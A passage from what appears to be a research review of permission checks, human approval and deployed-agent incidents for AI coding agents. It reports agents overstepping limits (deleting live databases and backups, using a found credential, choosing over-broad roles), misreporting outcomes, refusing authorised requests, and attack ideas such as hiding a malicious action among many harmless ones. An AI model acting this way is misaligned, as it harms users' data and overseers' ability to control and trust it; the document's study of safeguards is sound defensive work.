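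Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions fall between these extremes. Someone had recognised each of them as going too far, so there was usually some sign for a checker to detect. Even so, most of the misses came from misjudging consent, the weakness that AmPermBench isolates. The two sets of results are more compatible than the headline figures suggest, because both indicate that checkers recognise dangerous operations fairly well but judge permission badly.

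The miss rate depends on how a company's staff phrase their requests, so a company whose engineers write vague requests such as "clean up the storage" should not use 17% in its risk assessment. If one proposed action in 10,000 is dangerous, replacing the 17% miss rate with the 70.3% that Ji and colleagues measured raises the chance of at least one miss in 10,000 actions from 16% to about 50%. Vague requests also lead agents to propose dangerous actions more often. In the study by Yang and colleagues, requests that named their targets led to out-of-scope proposals in at most 3% of cases. For the vaguest requests, the share was 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex.

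### Stating the limits

To test whether missing rules caused most of the misses, Yang and colleagues added one statement to each request, specifying the permitted environment, owner and, for most tasks, software component. For example, a statement might let the agent delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the login component. The statements did not list the files. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again.

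| Product | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex comes from two runs. Both kinds of error fell, whereas Anthropic's second stage had reduced one and increased the other. The drop in Codex's false blocks was just short of statistical significance, so it could be due to chance.

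Some of the remaining misses arose because the checker couldn't identify the target. For example, a command to cancel job 4812 doesn't include the job's owner, who may be named only in the output of an earlier search. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't receive tool outputs. In the common procedure, with the limits stated, models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without those outputs and 4% with them. Withholding the outputs protects against planted instructions but makes these misses more likely. A harness could perhaps look up the owner in a trusted record and pass only that field to the checker.

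Codex had a different problem. Its reviewer approved some actions that the user hadn't permitted, even after correctly rating their authorisation as low. In one run, it gave this rating to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scale. Fixing this requires changing the approval policy, since the reviewer had already rated the authorisation of these actions correctly.

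The researchers also had the three agents repeat all 128 tasks with the limits stated. In these 384 reruns, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often failed for unrelated reasons. Stating the limits may therefore help more by guiding the agent than by informing the checker.

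These are best-case results, because the researchers wrote the statements from the answer key. They did not test incomplete or mistaken limits, or an attacker who adapts to the checker. Real users know less than the answer key contains. In the operations agent example, the engineer would have had to know that some folders with "test" in their names were still in use to protect the other team's data, but had overlooked this. It would be more reliable for the company to record who owns each folder once and apply that record to every request.

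#### Other tests of explicit rules

Three further studies give less direct support to the finding that permission has to be explicit. *Same Action, Different Justification* uses pairs of identical actions, only one of which is properly authorised. Models that received only the tool, target and parameters almost never told the pairs apart when they differed in what someone had delegated. A gate that also received trusted delegation records could tell them apart, at least in the researchers' own test environment.

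*SudoBench* (2026) tests whether agents themselves respect permissions, using pairs of requests in which only one is authorised. Without information about authorisation, models handled both requests correctly in only 5.8% of pairs. For confused deputy cases, stating the permitted scope raised the figure from 4.9% to 51.8%, still far below the near-perfect results of the reruns in the study by Yang and colleagues. Some models refused authorised requests because the data looked sensitive, or claimed without evidence in the context that a permission was missing.

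In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested automatic checkers on general safety rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. The checkers were mostly decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing any text. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, one leading model detected 89.3% of violations but interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. It checked every action against 23 rules, so even a few false alarms per rule added up. After Beno added examples of what each rule did and did not cover, detection rose to 98.2% and interruptions fell to 4.8%. Detection improved for all 23 models in this comparison, and for 22 of them on new scenarios.

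Beno works for a company that sells this kind of checker, and language models wrote and labelled the test cases. In the study, ten models detected every violation in very long actions, but only 65.2% of them after the software cut those actions to their first 16 kilobytes. Any checker that shortens its input needs a rule for handling the part it doesn't check.

Enforcing a precisely stated limit may not require a model. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a fixed filter placed between three programming agents and a mock service. One agent sent 11 forbidden requests, and the filter blocked them all. The study was also meant to test whether a written rules file would restrain the agents, but forbidden requests were too rare to tell, and a script error removed part of the comparison.

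### Judging a command by its effects

A checker can misjudge an action even when it has exact information about what the user allowed, because the text of a command doesn't always show what the command does. For example, `make clean` runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile lists under "clean", which could delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore built Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper first saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, which has no network access. It then runs the command in the sandbox and records which files change, which protected files the command reads and which outside addresses it tries to contact. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves the command, the changes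 stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

To test it, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-sounding request required the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request, command and files, except that the tool did no damage.

| What decided on the command | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
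|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with a substitute model | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, with the conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The third and last rows show the value of observation most clearly because the same model made the decisions in both. Without the report, the model prevented much of the harm by tending to block any unfamiliar tool, including most of the harmless ones. Predicting the effects from the code reduced harm further but didn't lead the model to block fewer of the safe twins.

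For the auto mode figure, Wu and colleagues ran Anthropic's auto mode classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with an agent from a third company, so the figure doesn't describe the product Anthropic ships. When they replaced that classifier with Caper inside Claude Code and kept the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

The timing of the decision also mattered. Another system, YoloFS, showed the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and left the agent to undo any damage. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

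On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 programming tasks, the gain was smaller. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without any checker, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. These figures use the benchmark's scoring after the researchers corrected errors in it, but Caper also did best under the original scoring. The share of tasks that the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% without a checker to 48.6% with Caper, because agents more often declined the task or stopped to ask the user. Running and restoring commands added about half a second for an approved command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one, and the model's decision took about three seconds more.

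Caper covers only shell commands, and it can restore only what is inside the sandbox. Malicious code might also detect the trial run and delay its harmful actions, and neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to Caper. For the recruitment agent, a trial run could list the 60 people about to receive a rejection if a dummy replaced the mail server. The operations agent works on shared storage outside any sandbox, so the company would need a test copy of that storage or a command that reports what it would delete. Either method could show that a folder would disappear, but the checker would still need the engineer's limits and the name of the folder's owner to decide whether to allow the deletion.

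## Studies of people approving agent actions

An engineer who receives a permission prompt knows things that a permission checker doesn't, such as which files her request was meant to cover. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how well people use this knowledge. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

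Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they did worst on the commands where a second check would have been most useful.

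Refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Security researchers call this decline in attention "approval fatigue". Some of the fall may have another cause, because testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Fatigue can't explain most of the approvals, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

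The results may not apply to a company's own staff, because the testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose from a bad command. An engineer whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. A single planted command is also unlike ordinary work, where many doubtful actions go only a little beyond what the user wanted. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which made auto mode's task easier too. It missed far more in tests where the danger depended on something the user had left unsaid. Anthropic, which published the result to support making auto mode the default, does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused.

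The experiment is still strong evidence that people can approve a dangerous command even when the prompt shows it in full. A company that relies on such prompts may have a complete record of human approvals that involved little judgement, which also matters for the oversight duty in Article 14.

### How practitioners decide

Asking for approval as the agent works is one of the most common safeguards. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found it in 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems.

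In October 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August that year, then based a survey on the main themes. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported.

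About three quarters of practitioners look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% look more closely at unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a common command that runs whatever code the script contains.

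Time pressure weakens review further. One interviewee with three hours to deliver work described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. An engineer might have clicked through her last 200 approvals only because she was in a hurry, and a system that learned from those clicks might approve the next deletion on her behalf. The "always allow" button has a similar problem, because a single click by a tired user approves every later action it covers.

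Several interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found extra files and an edited README, the file that introduces a project. Reading the access request more carefully might not have helped, because the request specified where the agent could work but not what it would do there.

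Refusing a request can be just as ambiguous. One practitioner debugging with Codex refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and tried another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest, but did not test, letting users choose between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out every approach that needs the password.

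The survey is better evidence of why people skim than of how often they do. Respondents were volunteers, and 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to check from a questionnaire. People's confidence is also a poor guide to how careful they are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced faults. They readily recognised a faulty result when a check visibly failed, but when the checks passed despite the fault, they often missed it and remained highly confident.

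### Rules that users write in advance

People tire of repeated prompts, so a designer might have them decide once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 US residents who don't work in software. They supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and personal data. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

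Yan compared three arrangements:

- **Approval of every action:** 34 people approved or refused each of the 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the 44 people in this group.
- **Users' own rules:** 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

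| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automated review was 14.5 points but not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups.

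The rules gave little protection, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was working. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

It is less clear why they approved so many actions. People who had chosen "never" received no prompts in that category, so those who did were probably already more permissive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the difference remains when everyone in the group is counted. The agent read private messages for 19 of the 35 people (54%), even though ten of the 35 had banned access to private information, compared with 12 of the 34 people (35%) who approved every action. Perhaps people assumed that any action that reached them had already passed some check, but Yan did not test this.

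Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the participants who had to approve each action, 88% allowed that call, and many of them may have welcomed it. Approvals are harder to defend when participants had earlier said the assistant should never take the action. Participants with "ask" rules received 56 prompts for such actions and approved 24 of them.

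The study was also a simulation, with no real money or messages. Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with its own rules, but the result was similar among the people assigned at random. The automated review isn't comparable to auto mode, because Yan's model never blocked an action itself.

"Never" rules protected people by stopping 31 overreaching actions without a prompt, but also blocked 11 required ones. In the private information category, "never" would have stopped all the overreach and none of the required actions, but only ten people chose it. People had to write the rule without knowing what would come up that day, so leaving the decision open was understandable.

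### Attention as a limited budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that every request uses up, including the harmless ones. The chance that the reviewer recognises a dangerous action is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here *ℓ* is the number of requests the reviewer has handled, and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before getting tired. Up to that point the reviewer catches every problem. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a given problem by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%.

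Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day, five of them dangerous, and a reviewer can review 25. A checker ranks the actions by risk, sends the riskiest to the reviewer and lets the rest run. If it sends ten, including two of the dangerous actions, the other three run without review. If it sends 30, including four of the dangerous actions, and all four are among the first 25 requests, the reviewer stops them and one dangerous action runs.

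If the checker sends all 100, the reviewer sees all five dangerous actions, say as the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th requests. The chances of catching them are 100%, 90%, 50%, 20% and 20%. On average the reviewer stops 2.8 and approves 2.2, more than twice as many as when the checker sends 30.

The last column of the table replaces Turan's reviewer with one who refuses 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did.

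| Requests sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions that run, Turan's reviewer | Dangerous actions that run, reviewer like Anthropic's testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 4 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

Sending 30 requests is still best, but saving people's attention has almost no benefit if they miss most dangerous actions even when fresh. Safety then depends on what the software blocks by itself.

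The example also assumes that the checker ranks actions well. If it picked 30 of the 100 actions at random, they would include 1.5 dangerous ones on average, and at least 3.5 dangerous ones would run, which is worse than asking about everything. The assumption matters because commercial checkers were poor at separating authorised actions from unauthorised ones when users did not state their limits.

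Turan's published result is a simulation too. It used no human reviewers, only 125 programming actions that Turan labelled by hand and weighted towards hard cases. With a capacity of 25, the simulated system let through the least danger (42%) when it referred 64% of actions to the reviewer. When it referred everything, 57% got through. The best point is below 100% because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way. The simulation shows where that point would lie if the assumption were true, and Turan proposes a study of real reviewers to test it.

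Yan's results neither confirm nor refute the model. Participants who got the most prompts blocked the most overreach, but they got only 18, which may be too few to tire them.

An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a system that referred 88% of harmless actions for review let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that referred 26% never let it through until there were about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 both systems let it through about 80% of the time.

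### Fewer prompts and approval of plans

The case for fewer prompts rests on the fall in refusals that Anthropic measured and on Turan's model. None of these experiments shows that reducing only the number of prompts makes people catch more dangerous actions. The closest test, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), concerned efficiency. It calculated where to put checkpoints in a long task by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The study did not compare the checkpoints with prompts for every action or measure whether they stopped dangerous actions.

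Reducing the number of dangerous actions that an agent proposes may help more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of supervising an agent in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them, according to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. This fits the earlier finding that agents rarely overreach when the request includes explicit limits.

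Approving a plan is one way to set such limits before the work begins. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they plan with the agent, set limits beforehand, watch it work and review the result. People also seem to engage more with plans than with permission prompts, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts.

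That difference is encouraging but doesn't show that people recognise danger in a plan. A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. A plan can also leave out a fact the user needs to recognise the danger. For example, a user who reads "Delete the old test folders" can't tell from it whether another team still uses one of them.

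*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends that people oversee changes to the terms of the task during the work, instead of approving individual actions. The operations agent, for example, would ask again before deleting anything outside the folders in the agreed plan. This would reduce prompts without treating the plan as permission for everything, but no one has tested whether it prevents harm.

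### Showing effects and reversibility

Better information in the prompt has the most direct support. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, explaining an action's consequence more than halved approvals of harmful requests, mainly because it gave people facts that a short description left out. But with the fuller prompt, their average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 43.0 out of 100, and the median decision took about twice as long. At that pace, 50 prompts would take about 28 minutes instead of 14. Few engineers would accept this, so a company that wants informative prompts also has to send fewer of them. Each participant made only 12 decisions, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through a long day of approvals.

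More explanation doesn't always improve people's judgement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In the researchers' earlier tests, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. An approval prompt should therefore focus on what will change, such as "this deletes 340 files, 12 of which a colleague edited yesterday". Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, could supply such facts because it runs a command in a sandbox first, but they tested its reports on a model, not people.

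Supervision can work when people know what to look for. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight web tasks alone and supervised an agent on eight others. Hossain and colleagues report that supervising helped people avoid manipulative page designs but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how susceptible 303 people were to deception through agents, recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort. Such warnings need to be rare, because they would soon become routine if an agent interrupted for every file.

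Practitioners also care whether they can undo an action, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state this and name the means of recovery. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into those that software can reverse exactly, those that someone can only compensate for, those that are difficult to recover from, and those that are irreversible. Moving a file to a recoverable bin would belong to the first group, and sending a mistaken rejection email, which someone can follow with an apology, to the second. The paper's classifier followed its rules in technical tests, and in a replay of recorded actions it slightly increased the number of harmless actions that needed approval. The study did not establish that the classifier reduces harm in real use.

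According to the same study, an action is reversible only if the system has a copy of the earlier state, the authority to restore it and a tested recovery method. Restoring the old state must also not destroy later work, and the action must not have had irreversible effects outside the system. An undo command alone isn't enough. For example, if the operations agent deletes a shared folder and a colleague creates a new one with the same name, restoring the old folder could overwrite the colleague's files.

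For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo, but nobody in the study tried this. A countdown for rejection emails that the recruitment agent prepares overnight would have to last until the recruiter arrives in the morning.

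## Usage data and incidents from deployed agents

In experiments on permission prompts and checkers, researchers choose the tasks. Records of everyday use cover far more actions, and they come from people who work on their own files and could be harmed by an agent's mistakes. But the companies that sell the agents hold most of these records and decide which figures to publish.

### Approvals in Claude Code

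According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence on its own that users approve too many requests. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%. OpenAI's Auto-review, a program that can't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. An analyst would also need to know how many requests users should have refused. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence because the company planted the dangerous commands and so knew which ones the testers should have refused.

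Users' settings show how many people have stopped reviewing some or all actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are broad, such as one that allows every Python command.

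These figures predate August, when auto mode became the default for most subscribers. They still matter for any provider whose safety case depends on a person reading each prompt, because that provider would now struggle to argue under Article 9 that nobody could foresee users switching the prompts off.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm, from a reversible change to a scratch file (0), through deleting rows from a live database (7), to irreversible damage to a whole company (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

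Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 for severity and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. They also don't show which mode is safer unless the pipeline flags sessions equally often in both. If it flagged 100 of 10,000 manually approved sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the published rates would mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with auto mode. Anthropic does not publish the number of sessions behind either percentage.

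Users also chose their own mode, and may have based the choice on how dangerous the work was. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks every action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many engineers do the same, manually approved sessions offer more chances to damage a live database, so their rate of serious harm would be higher even if people reviewed actions as well as the classifier does.

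Grading errors add further uncertainty. With a true rate near 2%, wrongly marking even 1% of harmless sessions as harmful would noticeably distort the result. The grader also had to judge what the user had asked for, which is what permission checkers most often get wrong. If it accepts weak evidence of consent as readily as the auto mode classifier does, it will miss some of the harm that the classifier let through. The comparison is reasonable evidence that auto mode isn't much worse than manual approval in practice, but it can't establish a precise ratio between the two.

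### What automatic reviewers refuse

OpenAI's automated reviewer rarely blocks an agent's actions. In the company's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer received 720, approved 713 and denied seven, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted a person.

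The sample measures convenience much better than safety. It doesn't include the number of approved actions that were harmful or the outcomes of the 9,280 actions that stayed inside the sandbox. OpenAI also warns that the ratios depend on the task, the environment and the sandbox settings. A company that gave its agents a less restrictive sandbox would send fewer actions to review and might record fewer denials, without being any safer.

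Denials can be just as hard to interpret. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 contained at least one auto mode denial. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but false blocks alone could produce that figure. In Anthropic's test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. At that rate, about one in ten sessions of 25 calls would contain a denial even if the agents never attempted anything dangerous.

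Individual cases are more persuasive. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.
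- Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

All three look like overeager behaviour or honest mistakes. The second also suggests that the agent's permissions were too broad, since only the classifier blocked the deletions. An account that could stop only the agent's own jobs would have prevented the deletions without anyone having to judge what the user wanted.

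### A study of 290 reports

Independent researchers rarely have access to session records, so they study what users report. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing file access. Of these, 205 came from the issue pages of software projects on GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. The paper excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

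Researchers classed 158 of 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses not yet shown to cause harm. They read 100 reports to define the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels and refined the definitions.

Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them, and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved a permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. Version control can't always undo a programming agent's mistakes, because it doesn't hold uncommitted work or personal documents.

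In cases where the agents' reaction was known, they acknowledged the harm only 21% of the time. They carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of these cases and made false statements about the outcome in 11%.

The study assigned causes to the model, the harness and the user's review, and one report could have several.

| Contributing cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Model chose a wrong action | 130 |
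| Model did not follow an instruction | 56 |
| Model followed planted instructions | 21 |
| Harness's safeguard failed | 147 |
| Harness's fixed policy did not suit the task | 130 |
| User had turned off approval | 80 |
| Permission prompt did not show the effect | 31 |

The harness contributed to the incident in 218 of the 290 reports, the model in 168, and the user's review in 105. In 77 of those 218, the harness restricted its own file tools, but the agent could take the same actions through a shell command. In 28 reports, the harness had dropped the user's instruction while shortening the record of a long session.

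Overly strict safeguards also did damage indirectly. One user of the programming agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Designers therefore have to consider what users will do when a restriction gets in their way.

#### Why the reports don't give a rate

The collection includes 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub's Copilot. These counts don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because nobody outside the companies knows how many sessions each product ran. If Claude Code had run ten times as many sessions as Copilot, it would have had about a third as many reports per session. Products with a public complaints page will also appear more often than products whose complaints go to a private help desk.

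In the study's cases where it was clear whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% never noticed. The unnoticed cases are known only because security researchers reported them. Since users can report only the harm they notice, the true share of unnoticed harm could be much larger.

This matters most for recruitment agents, because applicants who are wrongly rejected rarely find out that the agent made a mistake. A provider that found no public reports about these agents would learn very little about how often they make mistakes.

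### What makers disclose

Developers could fill some of these gaps by publishing their test results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. It covers three kinds of general-purpose agents: chat assistants with tools, browser agents, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. This was still the newest edition listed on the index's website in June 2026.

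For each of the 30 agents, the researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no internal safety test results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Testing the model alone would miss failures that the harness contributed to, as it did in many of the file-damage reports.

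Safety information was missing most often for business platforms, at 66% of entries, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Seven of the 13 business platforms described optional guardrails but no sandboxing or containment, so customers have to set up much of the protection themselves. Four agents that can work by themselves had no documented way to be stopped. An employer that builds a recruitment agent on such a platform would struggle to meet the oversight duty in Article 14, which requires a way to halt a high-risk system safely.

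The index measures documentation, so it may miss tests that a company runs but never publishes. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Developers have released many agents since the index's cut-off date, so its numbers are for the market of a year ago.

### A deleted course database

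In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. He wanted the website to share infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, his site for online courses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, Claude advised against this, but he decided separate setups weren't worth the cost and trouble.

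Grigorev managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services from a written description. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove. While cleaning up the duplicates, the agent said it would use Terraform to delete everything Terraform had created, because this would be cleaner than removing items one at a time.

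In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev writes that he let an AI agent run a command because it seemed logical to him. The command deleted the course site's live database, network and servers, along with the snapshots he had relied on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data within about a day, and he now pays 10% more for the cloud service.

The person supervising the agent had its explanation but not a list of what the command would delete. Terraform can produce that list before it acts, and seeing "database" in it would probably have stopped him. The case also shows that a backup the same account can erase reduces the harm from a mistaken edit but does not protect against a command that removes the whole setup.

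### A borrowed credential at PocketOS

The second deletion happened in late April 2026. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using the Cursor agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine fix in its staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent's login details didn't match. According to Botcrawl's timeline, it searched the project, found an access token for the cloud provider Railway in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live data.

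An AI agent deleted a company's production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes a 30-hour disruption to the business, whose customers depend on its software for reservations and payments.

The token had wider powers than PocketOS realised, and it was in a file that the agent could read. The agent did not stop to ask when its own login failed. Railway's interface then deleted the backups along with the data. Any one of three missing controls would have prevented the loss: a token limited to staging, a prompt before the deletion, or backups stored elsewhere.

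Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The delay is a design measure in the ISO/IEC guide's sense, and it protects the customers it covers whether an agent or a person gives the command.

Crane's title refers to a written confession by the agent, but the confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier action, it writes new text that fits the conversation, including any accusation in the question. The tool-call log can show that the agent looked for another credential after a login error. Any claim that it misunderstood the volume's purpose, or never considered it, is an inference. Most public information about the case also comes from the founder of the company that suffered the loss, who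 blames both the agent and Railway.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is much better documented. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to find and use a flaw in test software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

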